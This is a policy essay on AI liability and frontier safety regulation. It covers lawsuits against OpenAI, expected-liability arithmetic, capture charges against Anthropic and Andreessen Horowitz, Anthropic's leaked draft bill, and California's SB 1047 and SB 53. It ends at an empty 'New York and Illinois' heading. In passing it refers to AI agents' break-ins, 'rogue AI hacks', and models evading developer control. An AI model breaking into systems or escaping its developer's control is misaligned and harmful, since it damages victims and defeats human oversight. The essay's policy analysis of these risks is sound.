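The cases about violence against others are a better guide to a catastrophe, which would mostly hurt people who never used the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate accuses OpenAI of distributing a defective product that validated her son's paranoia. In the Florida case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's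 widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI wins on foreseeability, developers will have less reason to fear a suit over a crime like the blackout. But a developer whose own tests showed that a model could attack power companies would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable.

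State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state suits from October, which mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could lead to a ruling more relevant to the frontier dispute than anything in the chatbot cases.

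Litigation is slow. *Garcia* settled about 15 months after the complaint was filed, before the court had decided the main questions. Weil worries that if AI advances very quickly, companies will make their most important decisions before the first serious cases are over. Courts can't announce in advance how they will rule, so he thinks legislatures should clarify the rules.

Suing before a disaster is even harder, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show an injury that has already happened or is imminent, and a forecast of catastrophe may not be enough. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports in its headline that lawyers are skeptical of the idea.

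### Why a developer might skip a worthwhile precaution

Even a fast and predictable court could not collect money that a company does not have. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year.

A precaution that removes the risk costs $200 million a year, so it is well worth taking for society. But the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected liability is therefore

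0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year,

and only $25 million if victims win half the time. The company would be spending $200 million to save $25 million.

Sacks's other safeguard, market pressure, has the same limit. Even if customers were certain to abandon the company after a disaster, it could lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss would be at most $50 million a year.

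Liability works much better for smaller, more frequent harms. A 50 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm has the same expected cost to society, $500 million, but the company could pay the damages in full. Even if victims won only half the time, it would face $250 million a year in expected liability, so it would take the precaution.

Several changes could make a company take the rare catastrophe seriously. In each row below, victims win half the time unless the row specifies otherwise:

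| Change | Expected liability per year | Is the $200 million precaution worth it to the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $25 million | No |
| Victims always win | $50 million | No |
| The developer can pay $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for $100 billion on top of its assets | $75 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for all harm beyond its assets | $250 million | Yes |
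| Punitive damages of $45 billion after a near miss | $250 million | Yes |

The largest frontier developers are worth far more than $50 billion, which helps them pay damages. However, much of that value reflects investors' hopes for future sales and could collapse after a disaster, leaving less for victims to collect.

Insurance would have to be compulsory, because a company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. Insurers would also need to recognize good precautions and lower premiums for them, which is difficult without a record of past AI catastrophes. Nuclear power is a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident, up to a cap. The government also licenses every reactor rather than relying on insurers alone for safety.

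### Proposals to strengthen liability

The last row of the table follows Weil's proposal to award punitive damages when AI causes a small harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as punishment and to deter others. The company would pay for the larger risk it took, while it was still solvent and the courts were still working.

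To see where the $45 billion comes from, suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 million accident. A catastrophe would leave $450 billion unpaid, which is an expected $450 million a year. Recovering that from accidents that happen once in a hundred years requires

$450 million ÷ 0.01 = $45 billion per accident.

If victims win half the time, this adds $225 million to the company's expected liability, raising it from $25 million to $250 million. The company would then take the precaution, provided that the precaution also prevents the small accidents.

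The proposal solves the right problem, but it would be hard to carry out. Someone would have to prove how close the accident came to disaster, and an exaggerated estimate could bankrupt a developer over a minor accident. Most states also reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

The Constitution may be an even bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times $20 million in compensation would be $180 million, which is far short of $45 billion and would add only about $1 million a year to the company's expected liability. The court had upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the lead opinion pointed to the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip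 Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include almost everyone a near miss might have killed.

Weil has also worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that deal with models acting on their own. The bills would make the developer strictly liable if a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen it. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, has a similar aim. Such a rule would fit the agents' break-ins of 2026 much better than the blackout, where the hacker meant to do harm.

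The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Courts would decide whether a model was defective partly by looking at the developer's tests, security and safeguards against misuse, and at people's practical ability to stop the model.

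Developers would have to keep records of this work for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. They could not use contracts to shift their liability to smaller companies. To avoid being treated as the manufacturer, they would have to prove that someone else changed the model in a way they could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Developers of open-weights models may find this difficult, since people predictably fine-tune such models and remove their safeguards.

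The bill is broader than the institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which says that start-ups and university researchers would not be liable. A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it develops a general-purpose model that could cause death or severe psychological harm when operating without meaningful human control. A start-up's chatbot might meet the second test. The bill's duty to keep records also applies before any harm occurs, although the summary promises safety incentives "WITHOUT creating additional regulation".

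The bill would make cases easier to win but would not give developers more money to pay damages. It would at most raise the company's expected liability in the example from $25 million to $50 million. The bill's most useful provision may be joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the full amount from any company responsible for the harm. If a cloud provider worth $300 billion had distributed the model, and victims were sure to win, the provider's expected liability would be $300 million a year, so it would have good reason to insist on the $200 million precaution.

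### Proposals to limit liability

In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault, which would rule out joint and several liability. If the blackout did $1 billion in damage and a jury put 80 percent of the blame on the hacker and 20 percent on the developer, the victims could collect $200 million from the developer. They would have to get the other $800 million from the hacker, who probably does not have it.

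The firm also wants courts to presume that users, not developers, are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, with exceptions such as a product designed for wrongdoing. It concedes that developers are better placed than users to change how a model works, but argues that a developer afraid of lawsuits would block whole categories of requests, making the model less useful to everyone. The power company's engineers might then lose a tool that finds flaws before hackers do. The firm adds that small companies cannot afford long lawsuits, and that developers may stop releasing open models if they are liable for every later use.

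This is a fair argument against making developers pay for every crime, but it does not justify the damages cap the firm suggests. A $10 billion cap would reduce expected liability in the example to $5 million a year, even if the developer could afford to pay far more.

The guide cites the federal vaccine injury program and a 1994 law on small aircraft as precedents for its caps and time limits on lawsuits. The government approves products in both industries before they are sold, but Andreessen Horowitz would adopt the limits on lawsuits without that approval. The vaccine program also compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault, using a tax on each dose.

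The White House proposed its own limit in its March 2026 framework, which recommended barring states from making a developer pay when someone else uses its model to break the law. Tran points out that it is often unclear where a model's design ends and a user's conduct begins. The hacker's attack is unlawful use by a third party, but a jury might also blame weak safeguards. If Congress adopted the recommendation without defining that boundary, the patient's family might lose before a court looked at the safeguards.

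Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) that CAISI identify the industry's best practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity. A model that met them would get a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability under state law for that category. CAISI would raise the standard as the safest companies improved, so that their competitors had to keep up.

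The plan avoids writing today's methods into a statute, but a safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. The company in the example would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected liability of $25 million. Protection from many ordinary lawsuits might be worth far more, so the plan could work better for privacy or children's safety than for catastrophes. The best available practice may also be inadequate. Liccardo himself doubts that anyone can test models reliably, yet the plan would have CAISI decide which models deserve protection.

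Illinois legislators considered a more direct trade of liability protection for safety reporting. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would limit when people can sue frontier developers over "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI said the approach focused on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

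As described, SB 3444 could leave a merely careless developer liable for a $900 million accident but protect it after a $500 billion one. If liability deters catastrophes as weakly as it does in the example, a state might reasonably give up some of it in exchange for stronger precautions. But the bill mainly requires developers to publish reports, and describing a risk does not remove it. Victims would also lose whatever compensation the company could have paid.

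### Using liability and frontier rules together

A regulator can enforce a safety rule before a disaster, while the company can still pay. In the example, the precaution costs the developer $175 million a year more than the liability it avoids. A fine of $180 million a year for skipping it, if certain to be imposed, would make taking the precaution cheaper, and the developer would not need $500 billion in assets to pay the fine. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, whereas under liability the developer, which knows the model best, has to work that out.

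Frontier rules can also make lawsuits more effective. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence or proves a breach, a doctrine called negligence per se. Some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs already claim negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that counts such claims in four of the eight cases it discusses. A law that required developers to test for hacking ability would give the patient's family a similar argument if the developer had skipped the tests.

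Published safety frameworks can help even if they are not legally binding. If four of the five frontier developers test every model for attacks on power grids, the fifth will find it hard to argue that skipping the test was reasonable. Incident reports could also reveal the near misses that Weil's proposal depends on.

Liability and frontier rules conflict when complying with the rules removes the right to sue, as it would under Liccardo's safe harbor and, for the largest harms, under SB 3444. Neither the Future of Life Institute's bill nor Anthropic's June framework would do this. Under the bill, compliance with a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim.

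Keeping both creates a smaller problem, because a developer that fears lawsuits could publish a vague framework or run fewer tests. Andreessen Horowitz reasonably suggests protecting developers from extra liability for anticipating misuse or promptly reporting a failure. Legislators could keep a developer's incident report out of court while leaving the developer liable for the incident.

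## Who bears the cost of frontier rules and who gains from them

A safety audit that costs $10 million a year would take 25 percent of the revenue of a company with $40 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.03 percent for a company with $30 billion. Opponents of frontier rules think this difference explains why some of the largest developers support the rules.

They call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Capture can occur inside an agency, when officials grow too close to the companies they supervise, or earlier, when companies help write the law. No federal agency licenses frontier models yet, so the argument now is mostly about who writes the law.

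### The charge and the reply

In October 2025, shortly after California's governor signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit everyone in the industry.

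Andreessen Horowitz had made a broader version of the charge a month earlier. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) compares regulation to a moat around established companies, which have lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams and can pay a fine that a start-up may not survive. McCune also borrows the economists' story of baptists and bootleggers, who both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the baptists on principle and the bootleggers because it closes the legal shops. McCune casts sincere safety advocates as the baptists and companies protecting their market share as the bootleggers.

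His main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in Wall Street. More than a thousand community banks have closed since then, he writes, while the biggest banks have grown. But mergers had been reducing the number of American banks since the 1980s, so the act can't be the only cause. Dodd-Frank also reserved its toughest supervision for the largest banks. Small banks still struggled with the parts that applied to them, which is a good reason to write clear exemptions into an AI law.

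The charge that frontier rules protect large developers from competition fits poorly with how those developers behaved in 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it". The charge became more plausible in the summer of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for outside testing of frontier models. Axios pointed out that these three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

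### Three companies and four thresholds

Whether a rule burdens start-ups depends first on whether it covers them. The table applies four thresholds to three hypothetical companies, the two smaller of which each spend less than $1 billion a year on research and equipment.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Giant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Compute of its largest model** | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
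| **Annual revenue** | $40 million | $700 million | $30 billion |
| **SB 53:** 10^26, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Fully covered |
| **Anthropic, July 2025:** about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Exempt | Probably covered | Covered |
| **Anthropic, June 2026:** 10^25, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Exempt | Covered if at least $500 million comes from AI | Covered |
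| **A 10^25 line with no financial test** | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The start-up's model uses three times the compute threshold that Amodei proposed in June, but the company is exempt because it earns too little. California exempts the mid-sized company, but Anthropic's proposal would cover it. That company might well object, but it can afford an auditor on $700 million a year.

The last row shows what Sacks is worried about. It resembles the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk regardless of its developer's revenue, although the developer can contest that presumption.

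A revenue test can exempt a well-funded laboratory from the stricter duties. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion a year on research, and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, but has not sold anything yet. Under SB 53 it would have only the basic duties because it has no revenue. Anthropic's research-spending test would cover it in full, which is a better result because a model can escape even if its developer has no customers.

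### Will a 10^25 line catch start-ups?

In October 2026, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30 he argued that costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

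A threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute no longer marks the frontier. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Many models will therefore pass California's 10^26 threshold too, a few years later.

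Falling costs are the main reason. Suppose a developer rents chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours, and costs about $14 million. The start-up in the table would pay about $42 million for its model, slightly more than it earns in a year, though investors often cover such a gap. If the price of computing fell by a quarter each year, the $14 million run would cost about $6 million after three years. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

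Still, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, even for a threshold based on compute alone. Most AI start-ups don't train large models. They rent one from a big developer or download one and adapt it. With the financial test added, the rules cover a start-up only if its revenue passes $500 million. A company that started with $40 million in revenue and tripled it every year would have $360 million after two years and $1.08 billion after three, so by the time the rules applied, it could afford to comply.

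Sacks should therefore most want to protect the financial test in Anthropic's proposal. An Anthropic spokesperson said the October draft contained the June proposals. If that draft kept the financial test, Sacks was mostly wrong about start-ups; otherwise, he had found a serious flaw.

Congress could also let the compute threshold rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone else builds a bigger one. Developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same computation, so a model well below the threshold in 2029 might be as capable of attacking a power company as the best model of 2026. The power company may have better defenses by then, so regulators would have to measure the remaining risk before raising the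 threshold.

### What compliance would cost

Public complaints about cost contain few numbers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal AI bill that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, included incident reports and independent verification organizations. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice, which was otherwise supportive, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft had an "aggressive auditing regime" and that its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. The exposure of trade secrets is a real concern because the same auditor may inspect competing laboratories, but Hedger's statement included no cost estimate.

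Supporters of frontier rules tend to say that the extra cost is small. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing in part that it would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already do, such as publishing safety frameworks and test results. Such a law costs a company that already complies almost nothing, but it may cost its competitors a good deal. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it is the most plausible way for Anthropic to gain from frontier rules.

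The rivals who would pay are probably not start-ups, though. The Next Web lists only four companies that certainly meet Anthropic's June test, with Meta as a possible fifth. If Anthropic spends $100 million a year on safety testing anyway and a law makes xAI spend the same, Anthropic gains an advantage over xAI. The public also gains if the tests work. The same law can serve both a company's interest and the public's, which is why safety advocates (the baptists) and companies that stand to profit (the bootleggers) both support it.

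Exempt companies may still bear some of the cost. A bank that buys AI from a large developer might start asking every supplier for an independent audit, including exempt start-ups. Large developers may also pass on their costs to start-ups that rent their models. For illustration, if a developer with $30 billion in sales spent $50 million on compliance and passed all of it on, this would add about $1.70 to every $1,000 that a customer spends. That is a small burden, but a two-month delay to a new model could cost the same customer much more.

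### Open-weight models

Exempting small companies would not easily remove the burden on open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away cannot watch for misuse on other people's computers. It must also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so a fair test has to measure what the model can do without them. A closed model and an open one with the same hacking ability might then get different results, and only the closed one would be released.

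This difference follows from the risk itself and does not show that anyone rigged the rules. It would still help companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic, because free models put pressure on their prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that after Amodei defended the company's lobbying in December, some social media users asked whether its strategy might disadvantage open-source competitors.

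California's vetoed SB 1047 contained no ban on open source, so McCune goes too far when he writes that it would have imposed one. Critics more reasonably feared that the bill's safety duties and liability would deter developers from publishing their models' weights. How much a frontier rule costs start-ups may depend mainly on whether it has that effect. A ten-person company that builds its product on a free model loses a lot if the next version is never released, even though the law doesn't apply to the company.

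If the rules discouraged American companies from releasing open models, start-ups would probably turn to Chinese ones. Neither camp wants this.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. The draft is the best available evidence on the charge of regulatory capture because it shows what the company asked for when it did not expect the public to read the text.

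Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

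The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public framework in several places:

| | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Evaluators** | No financial ties to the developer; a system for rating and assigning them | Certify themselves and register with Commerce; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| **Grounds for blocking** | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds |
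| **Who decides** | An agency, with a court's approval as an option | A federal court |
| **State laws** | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | State frontier laws overridden |

The change in the first row is the hardest to defend. The company had warned about "evaluator shopping" in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but the draft did little to prevent it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim notes that the rival FRONTIER Act does set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

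To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of allowing the release.

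If tests showed that an unreleased model could help a hacker black out a city, the Commerce Department would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, even though no hacker had the model yet. A sensible judge would presumably weigh the risk of a blackout as well as the developer's lost sales, whatever factors the bill listed. But a developer with good lawyers could spend weeks arguing over what "imminent" means.

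Anthropic's draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not state laws on child safety and some other subjects. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act did much the same. Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This is strange for a company that expects AI to change drastically within a year or two.

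The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in other areas. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also calls it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because so much state law would disappear.

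Sacks thought the bill covered too many companies, and safety advocates thought it asked too little of them. Both could be right, but they accused Anthropic of different kinds of selfishness. Sacks says the company wants rules that hold back its competitors. The self-certified evaluators and court hearings would have helped every covered company, so they are poorly suited to holding back competitors and look more like protection from the government. Hashim reads the draft this way, as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Any company might have asked for court hearings after the Fable shutdown.

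#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic first stood by the text of its bill. Within days, it said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked to see the framework as legislation, and that the draft left out things Anthropic would like to become law. He then answered the main criticisms:

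- **Preemption:** Anthropic would rewrite the language so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. But some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that placed no limits on regulation.
- **Blocking:** The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces. It also wanted protection against abuse of the power. The government would keep its export controls.
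- **Risk thresholds:** These came from California law and did not remove anyone's liability. It was probably time to reconsider them.

The point about export controls means that federal officials could still have done what they did to Fable. The critics have a stronger case about the states, which would have lost powers.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplaces. He argued that regulators can weigh ordinary dangers against benefits, but that a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse this power. His approach handles an emergency better. A law could require a hearing within, say, five days of the order, which would give the developer some protection while reducing safety only modestly.

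On December 7 Amodei said he had not read the draft bill. According to EconoTimes, he said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete text, and that the preemption language was too broad. He said the company's position had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying. It is believable that a chief executive did not read a draft bill, but it is a little alarming here, since Amodei regards this legislation as urgent and his company had been showing the text to the people who would vote on it.

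### What the investors gain

Investors have a financial interest in light rules, just as Anthropic might have one in heavy rules. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the companies it invests in grow quickly and sell for a high price, and a rule that delays a product or deters a buyer reduces its returns. McCune says the firm built its political program to stand up for "builders", many of whom it funds.

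The firm's liability proposals deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's bill. It led a 2023 funding round for Character.AI, which later settled the *Garcia* suit. The owners of such a company would benefit financially from both a cap on damages and a presumption that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to say.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks also still held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI while shaping White House policy. He denied any conflict and had government ethics waivers. The waivers made his position lawful, but he still had a financial interest in the companies.

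The investors' interests are mixed. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in start-ups. If frontier rules protected the largest developers, including these two, from competition, the firm would gain from those stakes while its start-ups lost. Its opposition to the rules suggests that it expects them to cost its portfolio more than they would bring in.

Views on whether companies should help write AI rules do not divide strictly by camp. In *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Nathan Leamer, whose group has ties to the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to keep the people who build AI at arm's length. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought officials knew too little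 about AI to write good rules without the companies. If he is right, some company influence is unavoidable until the government hires more experts.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both camps also tried to influence congressional elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

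Brockman's role makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between investors and developers. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal safety rules in June while Brockman, its president, was funding Leading the Future, which the rules' supporters regarded as their main opponent. The group says it wants "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", so its stated position is compatible with OpenAI's.

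According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Leading the Future had $31 million left at the end of June after moving $20 million to affiliated groups, half of it to Think Big. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties. In September it chose four House Democrats to support in the general election: Emilia Sykes, Steven Horsford, Joe Morelle and Greg Stanton. It planned to spend at least $100,000 in each of their districts. That month more than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign workers asked their party's leaders to refuse the group's money.

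The industry seems to have gotten less for its money than it hoped. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in November, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought the issue of AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that year, so a group's record reflects its candidates' party as much as its advertising.

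### What a motive proves

A company's motive is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anyone can test Sacks's claim about the 10^25 line with public data and some arithmetic, and his investments don't affect the result. Other claims depend on trust because outsiders cannot easily verify what Anthropic says about its internal tests, or what Andreessen Horowitz says about start-ups that a law would have prevented.

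For claims like these, it helps to ask how likely the speaker would be to make them if they were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that frontier models pose a catastrophic risk, and then hears Anthropic ask for safety rules. If the company would ask with 90 percent probability when the risk is real and 60 percent when it is not, the chance rises to

(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 33 percent.

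If an independent scientist would issue the same warning with 90 percent probability when the risk is real and 10 percent when it is not, the warning raises the chance that the risk is real from 25 percent to 75 percent. By the same reasoning, an investor's assurance that there is little danger should not lower the estimate much.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Sacks opposes frontier rules but described Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon. In June, Anthropic asked for companies like itself to face fines that grow with global revenue. Amodei also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could see how much it gave up. Karpf cites Anthropic's boast of a $30 trillion market as evidence against its sincerity.

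The text of a bill is better evidence of whom it benefits than the character of either side. A bill written to protect established companies would probably cover small competitors, let the established companies choose their own inspectors, give them immunity for complying, or freeze the rules at what they already do. Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers and keeps liability, but its October draft let companies choose their inspectors and froze the standards. Letting the Commerce Department license inspectors and raise the standards over time would fix both problems, and it would cost start-ups nothing as long as the bill kept the financial test that exempts them.

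## State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier safety law. All three laws require large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but none lets officials stop a model's release. California's legislators attempted a much stronger law in 2024, and its failure explains a lot about the laws that followed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener wrote, passed the California legislature in August 2024. *California could be the first state to require standards* (Myrow, 2024) described the bill as an effort to prevent AI catastrophes by making companies test their large models.

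The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have needed to test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned release if the risk was still unreasonable, and it would have required an outside auditor to check compliance every year.

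The bill's central requirement was a duty to take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence cases. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. A company that spent $1 billion on that computing could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but they could have cited the statutory duty in an ordinary negligence case.

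Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Investors argued that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held liable for how others used them. OpenAI thought the federal government should handle risks to national security. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight California members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

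Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting.

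Newsom was right, when he vetoed SB 1047, that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, but a law can still be worth having for the models it covers. He also objected that the bill ignored the settings in which a model is deployed. That is an argument for regulating use, which does not help with a model that is capable of hacking before anyone has used it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and misses the same small models. The main difference was that SB 53 demanded less of developers.

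### From liability to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 strongly emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to try again. On July 9 he expanded SB 53, until then a much smaller bill, into disclosure rules for the largest companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* uses the experts' phrase for the approach, "trust, but verify".

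SB 53 got weaker before it passed. Wiener's July version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final act requires none. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

The enacted law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or ban the release of a dangerous model. A developer that faithfully follows a poor framework has probably obeyed the law.

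*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to SB 53, makes the best case for such a light law. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease that problem by producing evidence for later policy. This is close to the International Center for Law & Economics' argument for waiting, but it adds an important point: waiting is only valuable if somebody learns something in the meantime, and general law does not make developers reveal what they know.

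### New York and Illinois

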